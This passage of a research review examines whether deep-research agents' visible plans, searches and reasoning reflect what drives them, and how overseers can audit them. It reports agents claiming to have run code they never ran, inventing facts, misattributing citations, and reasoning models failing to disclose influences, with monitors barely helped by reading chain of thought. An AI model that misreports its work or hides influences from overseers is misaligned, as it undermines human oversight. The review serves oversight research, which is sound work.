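Pan and colleagues asked 15 frequent users of deep-research products to try InterDeepResearch on a task from a list and then on one of their own. Their average ratings on a five-point scale were 4.80 for making the research process transparent, 4.40 for flexible steering and 4.47 for satisfaction with the result. The study had no comparison condition, so participants could compare it with other products only from memory.

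The ratings also don't measure whether the results were correct. One participant said that trust built during the collaboration made them confident that the final report was truthful, but a user who had missed an error could have felt the same way. Prabhakar and colleagues report a satisfaction score of 4.8 out of 5 and a 50% reduction in the time users needed to reach an insight. These figures are weak evidence because they don't give the number of participants or describe the method.

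Ye and colleagues compared Deep Cognition with the deep-research products of Google, OpenAI and xAI. Thirteen graduate students each spent 30 minutes researching a question of their own with Deep Cognition, and put the same question to the other products. Deep Cognition scored 5.00 out of 5 for transparency, while Google's Gemini, the closest competitor, scored 4.00. Deep Cognition also led on real-time intervention, by 4.69 to 3.77.

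The students were less impressed by the reports. Deep Cognition's reports averaged 4.10 over six measures of quality, and Gemini's averaged 4.30. The largest gap was in relevance, where Gemini scored 4.62 and Deep Cognition 3.77. Deep Cognition's reports averaged only 2.52 without interaction, so the students' involvement seems to have raised them to roughly the level of Gemini's. Part of that gain may reflect the students' attachment to reports they had helped to shape.

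### One test of accuracy

Ye and colleagues also tested whether interaction led to more correct answers. They used 22 questions from BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of difficult web searches in Chinese. Deep Cognition answered 9 correctly on its own, the same number as the products from Google and OpenAI. It answered 16 correctly with four graduate-level users and 10 with four users who had middle-school-level knowledge.

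This is the best evidence from the four steerable systems that intervention can improve the outcome, but the test was small and doesn't isolate the effect of visible search state. The graduate-level users may have noticed mistakes in the agent's searches, but they may also have contributed facts or better search terms of their own. To separate these explanations, Ye and colleagues would have needed a group of similar users who could send the agent messages without seeing its queries and reasoning. The less knowledgeable users gained one correct answer, which suggests that seeing the search state does little for someone who can't judge it.

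In Ye and colleagues' rating study, the students tended to step in when clarifying the question and choosing sources, but they left the summarizing of web pages to the agent. One student said they would assume the AI could find useful information by itself. In the labor-market example, the agent could drop the word "unadjusted" while summarizing.

### Editing plans and trusting them

A much larger study by He and colleagues varied whether its 248 participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct its actions one at a time. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by late 2026 standards, and worked on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Its initial plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

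He and colleagues expected that editing a plan, like debugging a program, would make people more critical of it. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated trust averaged 51% among participants who could change nothing and 50% in each of the other three groups. Most people trusted the plan. Among those who couldn't edit, 81% to 97% trusted each correct plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one.

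The table shows how editing affected the plans and the results when the agent then acted without further correction. He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 to 5.

| Task | Initial plan | Plan quality without editing | Plan quality with editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
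| TV repair | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing significantly improved the results for the currency exchange and significantly worsened them for the alarm. The other differences in results could be due to chance, but editing significantly lowered the average quality of the plans. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they often changed plans that were already right.

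The effect may not be the same size for research agents. Part of the difficulty came from the rule that each step becomes one action, which participants had to learn from a tutorial. A user doesn't need to learn a rule like that to ask a research agent to compare earnings as well as unemployment.

Correcting the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting participants correct its actions, without editing the plan, raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. They could compare a specific itinerary with what the user had asked for. The Oregon error is similar. "Find Oregon's unemployment rate" is a good step in a plan, and the mistake appears only when the agent picks a page and copies a number from it.

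## Tests of whether an agent's record matches what drives it

A plan that users can edit may still be a poor guide to why the agent acts as it does when nobody edits it. Researchers have looked for mismatches between an agent's record and what drives it by comparing the agent's statements with its logged actions, altering a recorded step to see what changes, comparing the record with the model's internal state, and tracing whether the agent's queries came from its sources or its memory. Several of these experiments used agents much simpler than a deep-research product.

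### Statements and logged actions

The easiest test needs no new runs. An auditor checks a finished trajectory to see whether the agent did what it wrote that it would do. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of language-model judges for this, each of which looks for one type of failure. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. The Plan Quality judge assesses whether the plan suits the goal. The Plan Adherence judge checks only whether the agent's actions match the steps of its plan, or of a revised plan. Other judges cover the choice of tools, individual tool calls, logical consistency and wasted effort.

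Jia and colleagues used 117 trajectories from Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent in which one model plans and delegates searches to another. Experts had already marked the errors in these trajectories. Of the 281 errors in the half reserved for testing, human annotators classed 65 as failures to follow the plan and only 14 as flaws in the plan itself. Someone who approved this agent's plans without checking its actions would have missed most of its mistakes.

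Together the specialized judges found 267 of the 281 errors and cited the right step for 241. A single general-purpose judge found at most 154 and cited the right step for at most 138. Part of this advantage comes from using several judges, which gives more chances to notice each error, so the rate of false alarms matters too.

That rate is hard to establish. The Plan Adherence judge caught 58 of its 65 errors, but its precision was only 0.52, which would normally mean that about half its flags were wrong. Jia and colleagues suggest that some of those flags were genuine errors that the experts had overlooked. The published accuracy points to a different explanation, because it fits a calculation over the 281 known errors alone:

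$$\frac{58 + 163}{281} \approx 0.787$$

Here 163 is the number of errors of other types that the judge correctly did not flag. On this reading, the remaining 53 "false alarms" were real errors that the annotators had labeled as another type. If so, the figures don't show how often the judge flagged a step that had no error.

The test also requires a written plan. Jia and colleagues couldn't use the Plan Adherence judge on a coding agent or a commercial data agent, because neither put its plan in the trace. Recording plans as Q+ does has the advantage of meeting this requirement.

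In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's actions with a recommended procedure rather than with the agent's own plan. They wrote checklists for 15 questions from GAIA and five new questions, then ran an open-source research agent on three OpenAI models. A judge model marked each checklist item yes or no based on the full trajectory.

One new question was how many points Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen said "leave me alone". The agent had to identify the Räikkönen race, look up the next one, find its results and the drivers' ages, and add up the points with a code tool.

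- With o3-mini, the agent skipped the calendar and made up the next race. It then pretended to run code to add the points. It scored 25 out of 100 for compliance and got the answer wrong.
- With GPT-4.1, it found the right answer, 46, and scored 84. Its only lapse was to add the points without the code tool.
- With GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 97 but got the answer wrong, because it made a mistake about which drivers to count.

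o3-mini answered six of the 15 GAIA questions correctly with a compliance score of 44, while GPT-4.1 mini answered five correctly with a score of 70. These samples are tiny, but they include clear cases of an agent claiming to have done work it hadn't. Such claims are easy to detect because the trajectory contains a statement about running code but no call to the code tool.

However, compliance differs from faithfulness. An agent that openly adds numbers without a tool breaks the procedure but describes itself accurately. An agent that follows its own plan perfectly may have chosen its actions first and written the plan to match. Comparing statements with actions can't rule this out, so other experiments change the record.

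### Altering a recorded step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, had an agent based on GPT-4o write out its reasoning in steps and then answer a question. Khanzadeh replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, let the agent regenerate everything that followed, and compared the two answers with the score

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*).$$

Here $a$ is the original answer, $a^*$ is the answer after the edit, and $S$ is their similarity from 0 to 1, as judged by another model. A score near 0 means the edit barely changed the answer. If the edit was also a strong contradiction, Khanzadeh counted the case as a faithfulness violation.

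The violation rate was 96% for scientific questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one run, the agent had to start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change, but its final answer was almost identical to the original one. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the model's existing knowledge determines the answer, and the written reasoning is largely "Reasoning Theater".

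The size of the experiment is unclear. The set-up mentions 500 questions, but the overall violation rate of 77% in the discussion is based on 30 traces. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12, which makes 35 for those two subjects alone.

A more basic problem is that an unchanged answer doesn't show that the agent ignored the edited step. The agent may have read the step and rejected it as false. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often later identified the contradiction and went back to its original answer. Khanzadeh counts this against faithfulness because the false step didn't determine the outcome, but reasoning that catches a false premise is useful. The low violation rate in mathematics also fits this explanation, since a model that can't recall the result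 of a calculation has less to check a false step against.

A better experiment would make an edit that the agent has no good reason to reject. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate record, such as adding up the scores on a marking rubric. The experimenter corrects a wrong entry or alters a right one, and the rule then gives the one answer the model should produce. If the model keeps its old answer after a correction, we can't explain this by saying it spotted a false premise.

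The point at which an experimenter intervenes in a run may also matter. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted part of an earlier run, including its tool calls and reasoning, into an agent's history before a new attempt. Inserting part of a successful run helped only when that part stopped one or two steps short of the end. This might mean that early steps have little influence on what agents do later, although a nearly complete run may have helped just because it contained most of the solution.

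### The record and the model's internal state

A third approach examines the model's internals. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9×9 grid world, a simple simulated maze where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move left, right, up or down, the agent saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing.

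A neural network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Okcu and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open from these activations. They also estimated how much the agent valued each situation from the moves it tended to make. They then defined the belief-action gap as

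$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(a)],$$

where $a$ is the move the agent made, $V$ is the estimated value of where a move leads, and the average is over the positions that the probes consider possible. If the best available move is worth 2.0 on average and the agent makes one worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. A large gap means that the agent's move fits poorly with what it appears to represent about its situation.

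Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 before the written reasoning to 0.27 after it, so reasoning seems to bring the agent's actions closer to its beliefs. But these figures rest on rough estimates. The model of the agent's values correctly predicted 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time.

The evidence on timing is more direct. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move no longer changed, and the median commitment came about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions they could also identify where the text announced a choice, and in all but one the preference had settled earlier. The median gap was 523 tokens, or several hundred words. An observer who dated the decision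 by the announcement would place it much too late.

But the text did influence which move the agent preferred. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the agent's second-favourite move was correct, the preference always switched to that move if the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the preference switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6%. By contrast, pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

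So a model may choose an action before it writes the decision down, and still be quite sensitive to what the record contains. It can also write something true and not act on it. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

These findings may not carry over to web research. Choosing a search query is much less constrained than choosing among four moves, and the experiment used one small model on one fixed map. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain certain information, which the model might not use. Still, forcing an early answer doesn't require access to the activations, so researchers could try it on a search agent.

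### Searching to discover or to confirm

A research agent may already have an answer when it starts. Its record could then list every query and page accurately and still mislead readers about where the answer came from. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates this with three experiments on existing questions and a new benchmark.

In the first experiment, the models worked without their search tools. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions from memory in at least one of four attempts. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average was 38.9%.

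The second experiment gave the agents a search tool but removed from its collection every document that supported the right answer. The agents' average score fell from 26.1% when they answered from memory to 6.2% when they used the search tool. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this collapse as a sign that agents use search to confirm their guesses and lose direction when they find no confirmation. But the agents may have declined to give answers they couldn't support, which would presumably score zero even though many users would want that behaviour. Some of the remaining documents were also deliberately misleading, so the agents may have followed bad evidence instead of looking for support for an earlier guess.

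The third experiment is more informative about the agents' records. It traced whether the key information in each query first appeared in retrieved text or in the model's own reasoning. In the lighthouse example, "Edwin Carle architect birthplace" would count as coming from retrieval, because the agent had just read Carle's name on a page. A search for "Ruth Amsel" before any page mentioned her would count as coming from the model.

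For every model in this analysis, more than half the queries came from the model, and the share rose above 60% later in the run. Good researchers also form guesses and test them, so this isn't a fault in itself. But the agents seldom used what they found. After an agent retrieved evidence for the right answer, that evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This figure could miss evidence that the agent used later or without mentioning it.

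The new benchmark is meant to remove the advantage of memory. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before it was built. All the models scored below 2% without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. People who used only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem harder to research. Newer agents may well score higher, but the comparison suggests that prior knowledge accounted for a substantial part of these models' apparent search ability. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which has 800 automatically written questions in English and Chinese, also uses recent facts to keep agents from answering from memory.

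A Q+-style record has no field for an answer the model already had before its first search. An agent could guess the architect's birthplace, then find a page that agrees and cite it. The citation would support the claim, even though the claim came from the guess. Tracing the source of each query requires only the log and can expose some of these cases, but not those where the model never wrote the guess down.

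### How often reasoning models disclose an influence

Researchers have also tested whether models mention an influence that the experimenter planted. They usually add a hint to a question, find the cases where the hint appears to affect the answer, and check whether the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Anthropic called its results from such tests "not encouraging news" for plans to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

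More recent results vary widely by model. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it influenced them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. The scoring method also matters, as a second procedure put the average at 82.6%.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) is more relevant to research agents because it varied where the influence came from. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They added information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. This was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history,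 from which the model had to infer the preference.

Gema and colleagues then measured how often an answer followed the preference without any statement in the reasoning that the model had decided to tailor it:

$$\text{undisclosed} = \text{followed} \times (1 - \text{disclosed when followed})$$

If a model follows the preference in half of its answers and discloses the decision in 60% of those, 20% of all its answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without disclosing the decision.

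All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the information came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The undisclosed share was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages. A research agent gets most of its information from tools, often as raw web pages, so it mostly works under the conditions in which these models disclosed less.

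Asking the models to disclose more didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told them to name the source of each relevant piece of information, the difference between the two channels narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because user messages had more undisclosed influence than before.

They also tested whether another model could detect the tailoring. Their monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer helped very little, raising the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained about 0.02 in both cases.

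The experiment is a limited guide to research agents. Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call in advance, so the model never chose to look anything up, and a user's politics is a different kind of influence from a statistic on a web page. Absolute disclosure rates were also higher for every model under a second judge, although the main differences remained.

Reasoning that omits an influence can still contribute to the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models write statements that help them reach an answer, and that mentioning an influence may not help. The influence could then nudge many small steps, each of which still contributes to the result.

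### An untested experiment on Q+

Nobody seems to have applied these methods to the kind of record that Zhang and colleagues designed, but an experimenter could do so by editing entries partway through a run. The design below is a proposal, without experimental results.

Take the lighthouse run just after the agent has proposed query C, "Edwin Carle architect birthplace", and before it has run it. The experimenter copies the run, deletes C from one copy and restarts both copies many times. The effect of the entry is

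$$\Delta = P(\text{C runs} \mid \text{C kept}) - P(\text{C runs} \mid \text{C deleted}),$$

where "C runs" includes any close paraphrase. With 100 restarts of each copy, the standard error of $\Delta$ is at most 7 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

The experimenter must delete C from both the program's frontier and the transcript, since the model could otherwise still read it in its own earlier call. The program must also accept C if the agent proposes it again, or the experiment would test the program's rules instead of the model. The replay could follow *CausalFlow* (2026), which replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes all the later steps, and uses the program's own log to determine which steps depend on which. A web agent would also need stored search results, so that changes on the live web aren't mistaken for effects of the edit.

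Deleting C would probably have little effect, because the agent has already noted "Architect: Edwin Carle" and anyone who knows the question could work out the next search from that. A small $\Delta$ would therefore mean that the entry was redundant, not that the agent had ignored its plan. A query that is hard to reconstruct, such as one based on an unusual idea about where to look, would make a better test.

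Reversing the sufficiency note requires more care. If the experimenter changed a justified "insufficient" to "sufficient", the agent might keep searching because it noticed that a fact was missing. *Project Ariadne* has the same problem. The lighthouse run is better suited to this test because its note was wrong. The experimenter could replace "Sufficient: architect and birthplace both found" with "Insufficient: the page names two architects, so check who designed the present tower". The new note would be true, so the agent would have no good reason to reject it.

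| Edit | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a query from the frontier | The agent runs it much less often | The entry helped to produce the search |
| Delete a query from the frontier | The agent runs it about as often | The entry was redundant, or the agent wasn't using it |
| Replace the wrong "sufficient" with a true "insufficient" | The agent looks for the second architect | The note affects when the agent stops |
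| Replace the wrong "sufficient" with a true "insufficient" | The agent still answers "Wenbury" | Something other than the note determines when it stops |

A change in behaviour could also come from the act of editing the record. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which compares a model's activations with and without a written plan in its history, notes that adding a plan also changes the length and structure of the text. It recommends comparisons with filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases. For Q+, the experimenter could delete an irrelevant query, or reword the sufficiency note without changing its meaning. If those edits changed the agent's behaviour as much as the original edit did, the content of the entry would not be the cause.

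Forcing the agent to answer early would help to interpret the note. If it already answers "Wenbury" almost every time just before it assesses its progress, then it chose its answer before writing the note, even if editing the note could still reopen the search. Running the same question without tools would show whether the model could name a birthplace before searching.

The result would depend on the system's design. In Q+, the sufficiency note is only a record, and the model decides what to do next. In H-Search, the program acts on the model's reply of "finish" or "continue_search", so reversing that reply would necessarily change the run. The reply controls when the search stops, but the test wouldn't show why the model gave it.

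### What an observer can check without trusting the model

A sceptic could conclude from these findings that visible search state is worth little. Models' accounts of their work leave out influences, report decisions after they have been made, and sometimes include work that wasn't done. If the record is the model's own account, an overseer who uses it depends on the model they are checking.

The best reply is that much of the record isn't the model's own account. In Q+, for example, the program produces the explored set, so the set doesn't depend on what the model believes or writes. Gritta and colleagues had the actual tool calls, so they could tell that o3-mini had only pretended to run code. *LiveBrowseComp* likewise traced the origin of queries by comparing them with retrieved text rather than by asking the agents why they had searched.

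Such a log also makes declared state more useful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) counts tool traces as visible reasoning and treats faithfulness and validity as separate things to evaluate. An auditor can test whether a recorded step is correct even if it wasn't the real reason for what followed. In the labor-market example, the agent's note that it has found comparable rates is wrong whether or not the note influenced its answer.

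This reply is limited because the checks cover what the agent did and whether its statements are true, but not why it preferred one source to another. Still, an overseer can catch and correct many errors without knowing the agent's reasons. For example, they can see that it never looked up earnings in Ohio and ask it to do so.

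## DeepHalluBench: what audits of visible research steps find

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked the visible steps of six research agents without relying on the agents' own account of their reasons. They tested five commercial products (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok) and Salesforce's open-source system. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 difficult requests. An automated auditor examines everything visible in each run, including the final report.

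Zhan and colleagues use "hallucination" for every kind of error that DeepHalluBench checks for. The word usually means a made-up statement, but here it also covers searches that leave out part of the request and evidence that the agent found but didn't use.

### Rebuilding a run from a web page

Most of the commercial products offered no affordable way to get a structured log, so Zhan and colleagues worked from the web pages that users see. They used parsing programs and a language model to sort the text on each page into loops of planning, searching and summarizing. They counted the final report as the last summary, then compared the reconstructed runs with the original pages.

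Next, a language model split each run into small units. It divided the user's request into sub-queries, each stating one restriction, such as a date or a place. It divided plans into atomic actions, and summaries into atomic claims with their citations attached. For example, "I found some roles, but I need to search more" contains one claim and one action. A second pass corrected bad splits and replaced pronouns with names so that each unit made sense by itself.

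In this step, Zhan and colleagues told the model to discard statements containing words such as "may" or "likely", because such statements are hard to verify. A made-up figure introduced with "likely" would therefore escape the audit, and an agent that hedges a lot could look better than one that doesn't.

### Four types of error

Grounding errors are claims that the agent's sources don't support. The auditor compares each claim in the final report with the documents it cites. If they don't support it, the auditor searches everything else the agent retrieved. A claim is misattributed if another retrieved document supports it, and fabricated if none does. For claims made earlier in the run, the auditor searches all the retrieved documents from the start. If it finds no support, it also accepts a claim that follows reasonably from earlier supported claims. The rate of grounding errors is

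$$H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabricated}}| + |C_{\text{misattributed}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|},$$

where each $C$ is a set of claims. A "fabricated" claim may still be true, since the model could have remembered a fact that none of the retrieved pages contains.

Intent errors are failures to pursue what the user asked for. A deviated action is a planned step that misreads the request or has nothing to do with it. A neglected restriction is a part of the request that no action addressed. With $A$ for sets of actions and $Q$ for sets of sub-queries, the score is

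$$H_I = \frac{|A_{\text{deviated}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|} + \frac{|Q_{\text{total}} \setminus Q_{\text{addressed}}|}{|Q_{\text{total}}|}.$$

The second fraction measures whether the agent tried, so an agent that planned a search for earnings and found nothing would still get credit for addressing earnings. The score can exceed 1 because it adds two fractions with different denominators.

Propagation errors are actions that look sensible but rest on an earlier error:

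$$H_P = \frac{|A_{\text{propagated}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|}.$$

Noise-induced errors occur when the agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it. The auditor groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the request. Each ignored cluster $c$ receives the penalty

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},$$

where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the cluster, $R_c$ is its rank, and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. The noise score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored half its evidence.

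### Scoring a small run

Suppose the request to compare Ohio and Oregon has five restrictions: unemployment, earnings, the two states, the past year and official statistics. In this invented run, the agent plans four actions:

| Action | Auditor's verdict |
|---|---|
| Search official statistics for Ohio's unemployment rate over the past year | Correct |
| Search official statistics for Oregon's unemployment rate over the past year | Correct |
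| Search for the number of workers laid off when an Oregon sawmill closed | Propagated error |
| Look up the minimum wage in Washington State | Deviated action |

The third action is an error because the agent had just written that a sawmill closure raised Oregon's unemployment, although no page mentioned one. That claim is fabricated. In the report, the agent gives Ohio's rate correctly but cites the Oregon newspaper for it, so that claim is misattributed. The other eight of its ten claims pass, and it never searches for earnings. The scores are

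$$H_G = \frac{1+1}{10} = 0.20, \qquad H_I = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5} = 0.45, \qquad H_P = \frac{1}{4} = 0.25.$$

Suppose the search for Oregon's rate also returned an official table of adjusted rates, but the agent took the unadjusted rate from the newspaper. The auditor forms four clusters and ranks Oregon's table first, followed by Ohio's table, the newspaper article and some local political news. The agent used only the second and third. If each table has two passages, ignoring Oregon's table adds $2 \times 2 / 1 = 4$ points to the penalty, while ignoring the political news adds nothing. In the worst case, the agent would have ignored both tables, for a penalty of 6, so the noise score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

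The auditor would probably accept the claim about Oregon's unemployment rate, because the newspaper article contains the number. It would record that the table was unused but would not detect that the report compares two different kinds of rate. It might even reject a correct comparison in the final report, because it requires support from a single document and neither state's table mentions the other state.

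### How well the auditor works

Zhan and colleagues tested the claim checker on two existing datasets. It correctly judged 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, which it checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% of those in SciFact-Open, which it checked against scientific abstracts. The second figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy, because the researchers used FEVER to choose some of the checker's settings, and the developers of the small model that handles easy cases trained it partly on FEVER data.

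The auditor's error rate of about one in eight is as large as many of the fabrication rates it measures, so differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence that one agent fabricates less than another. The auditor may also undercount grounding errors, because Zhan and colleagues instructed it to accept claims in ambiguous cases.

The datasets don't test the other parts of the audit, such as splitting text and detecting propagated errors. For these, two people with fact-checking experience independently reviewed 20 runs that weren't in the benchmark, containing about 8,800 claims and actions. They agreed with each other at 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This figure doesn't measure how often the auditor was right.

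The reviewers settled their disagreements, and the team used the results to improve the auditor's instructions. Over three rounds, the share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to about 4%. All three rounds used the same 20 runs, so the rate on new runs may be higher. The 4% figure also doesn't fit the paper's rating scale. The top level allows at most five minor discrepancies per run, but 4% of the roughly 440 units in an average run is about 18. The percentage may refer to larger units than single claims and actions.

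A complete manual check would take a lot of work. One pass through the 20 runs took the reviewers 25 to 50 person-hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per run, even though they spent only 10 to 20 seconds on each unit, which is hardly enough time to read a source.

### Results for six agents

The benchmark's 100 requests are deliberately difficult. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks and kept the 75 with the highest error scores. They made the other 25 by taking answerable questions and changing a detail in each so that it no longer had an answer. In one description of a person, they replaced Columbia University with the University of Idaho.

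The results therefore don't show how often the agents fail on ordinary requests. Choosing requests by the auditor's own scores could also favour those on which it raises false alarms.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected restrictions | Deviated actions | Propagated errors | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.28 |
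| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

The Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen agents all had combined fabrication and misattribution rates of 22% to 23%. They differed more in the type of error. OpenAI's agent fabricated more claims but misattributed fewer, while Salesforce's had a low fabrication rate and by far the highest misattribution rate.

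The agents rarely took actions that were irrelevant to the request, but most of them, with OpenAI's agent doing much better than the others, often left part of it unaddressed. According to OpenAI's developer guide, ChatGPT has another model clarify the request and rewrite it in more detail before research begins, which may explain the difference. Developers who use the research models directly don't get this step automatically, so the result may not apply to them.

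The propagation rates look very low, but they may be underestimates. Zhan and colleagues write that the auditor judges each action against earlier findings from a store of supported claims. If the store excludes unsupported claims, it is unclear how the auditor could recognize an action based on one.

Half of the requests, 25 answerable questions and 25 unanswerable ones, called for short answers that could be marked right or wrong. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall accuracy on these, 40%, but it answered none of the answerable questions correctly. It scored only by reporting that it had found no answer, which it did for 20 of the unanswerable questions. Gemini never reported finding no answer to an unanswerable question. OpenAI's agent was right on 7 answerable questions and 7 unanswerable ones.

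Zhan and colleagues conclude that only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents could really distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, but their figures for Perplexity suggest otherwise. Its agent reported no answer for 21 of the 50 questions, and only 8 of those were unanswerable, so it seems to have given up on 13 answerable ones.

### Early errors and unused evidence

To study how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues linked errors in the same run into chains when one claim implied another or when an action relied on a false claim. They call the first error in a chain its source. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of source errors occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's runs had a larger share of late errors, over 40%.

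Zhan and colleagues take the first result as evidence of a "domino effect" and recommend correcting errors early. But the source of a chain is by definition its earliest error. If errors occurred at random times and formed chains of two, the chance that the source fell in the first third would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{5}{9} \approx 56\%.$$

The expected share would be higher for longer chains and lower if most errors occurred in the final report. Without a comparison to that share, 57% is weak evidence that early errors are especially harmful. A link may also show only that the agent repeated a false claim from its summary in the report. Correcting the claim early could still prevent the repetition, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test whether correcting errors improved the reports.

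The paper also found that agents used more of the evidence they retrieved early. In later stages, they used fewer passages and tended to get worse noise scores, even when the quality of the retrieved documents improved. The paper calls this an "Anchor Effect" and suggests that agents stop paying attention to new information once early findings fill their context. Another possibility is that an agent that already has an answer doesn't need a second source, and the auditor could count the unused source as neglected.

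In a test on 20 requests, Zhan and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o model in Salesforce's agent with GPT-5. The share of evidence use in the early stage barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.4%. This suggests the pattern comes more from the agent's design than from the model. The bias is fairly mild in this system, since an even spread over the three stages would give 33%.

The agents also tended to use information that appeared repeatedly. The clusters Gemini used had 4.0 passages on average, while those it ignored had 2.5. Zhan and colleagues call this "Homogeneity Bias". Part of it may come from their counting method, which treats a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it. If an agent used each passage with a probability of 20%, regardless of repetition, a cluster of one passage would count as used 20% of the time, but a cluster of four would count as used $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of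 the time.

Even among clusters of similar relevance, all six agents ignored the small ones more often. This rules out relevance as the main explanation, but larger clusters also had more chances to count as used. Overseers should still look for important facts that appear on only one page, because an agent's report would not show that it had ignored them.

### What the audit adds to the final report

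An audit of a finished report can show that a cited page doesn't support a claim, but not whether the agent found support elsewhere. The correction depends on this, because a misattributed claim needs a new citation, while a fabricated one needs new research or removal.

The run also shows which evidence the agent found but left out. In the invented run, only the record of retrieved documents shows that the agent already had Oregon's adjusted rates.

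When an answer was wrong, Zhan and colleagues also asked a language model to find the earliest error responsible, a task that SearchAuditBench tests directly. This error was often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. But in some runs, the model found no errors before the agent made up its final answer. An overseer who saw only correct steps up to that point would have had no warning, so auditing the process can't replace checking the answer.

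### Missing traces and hidden causes

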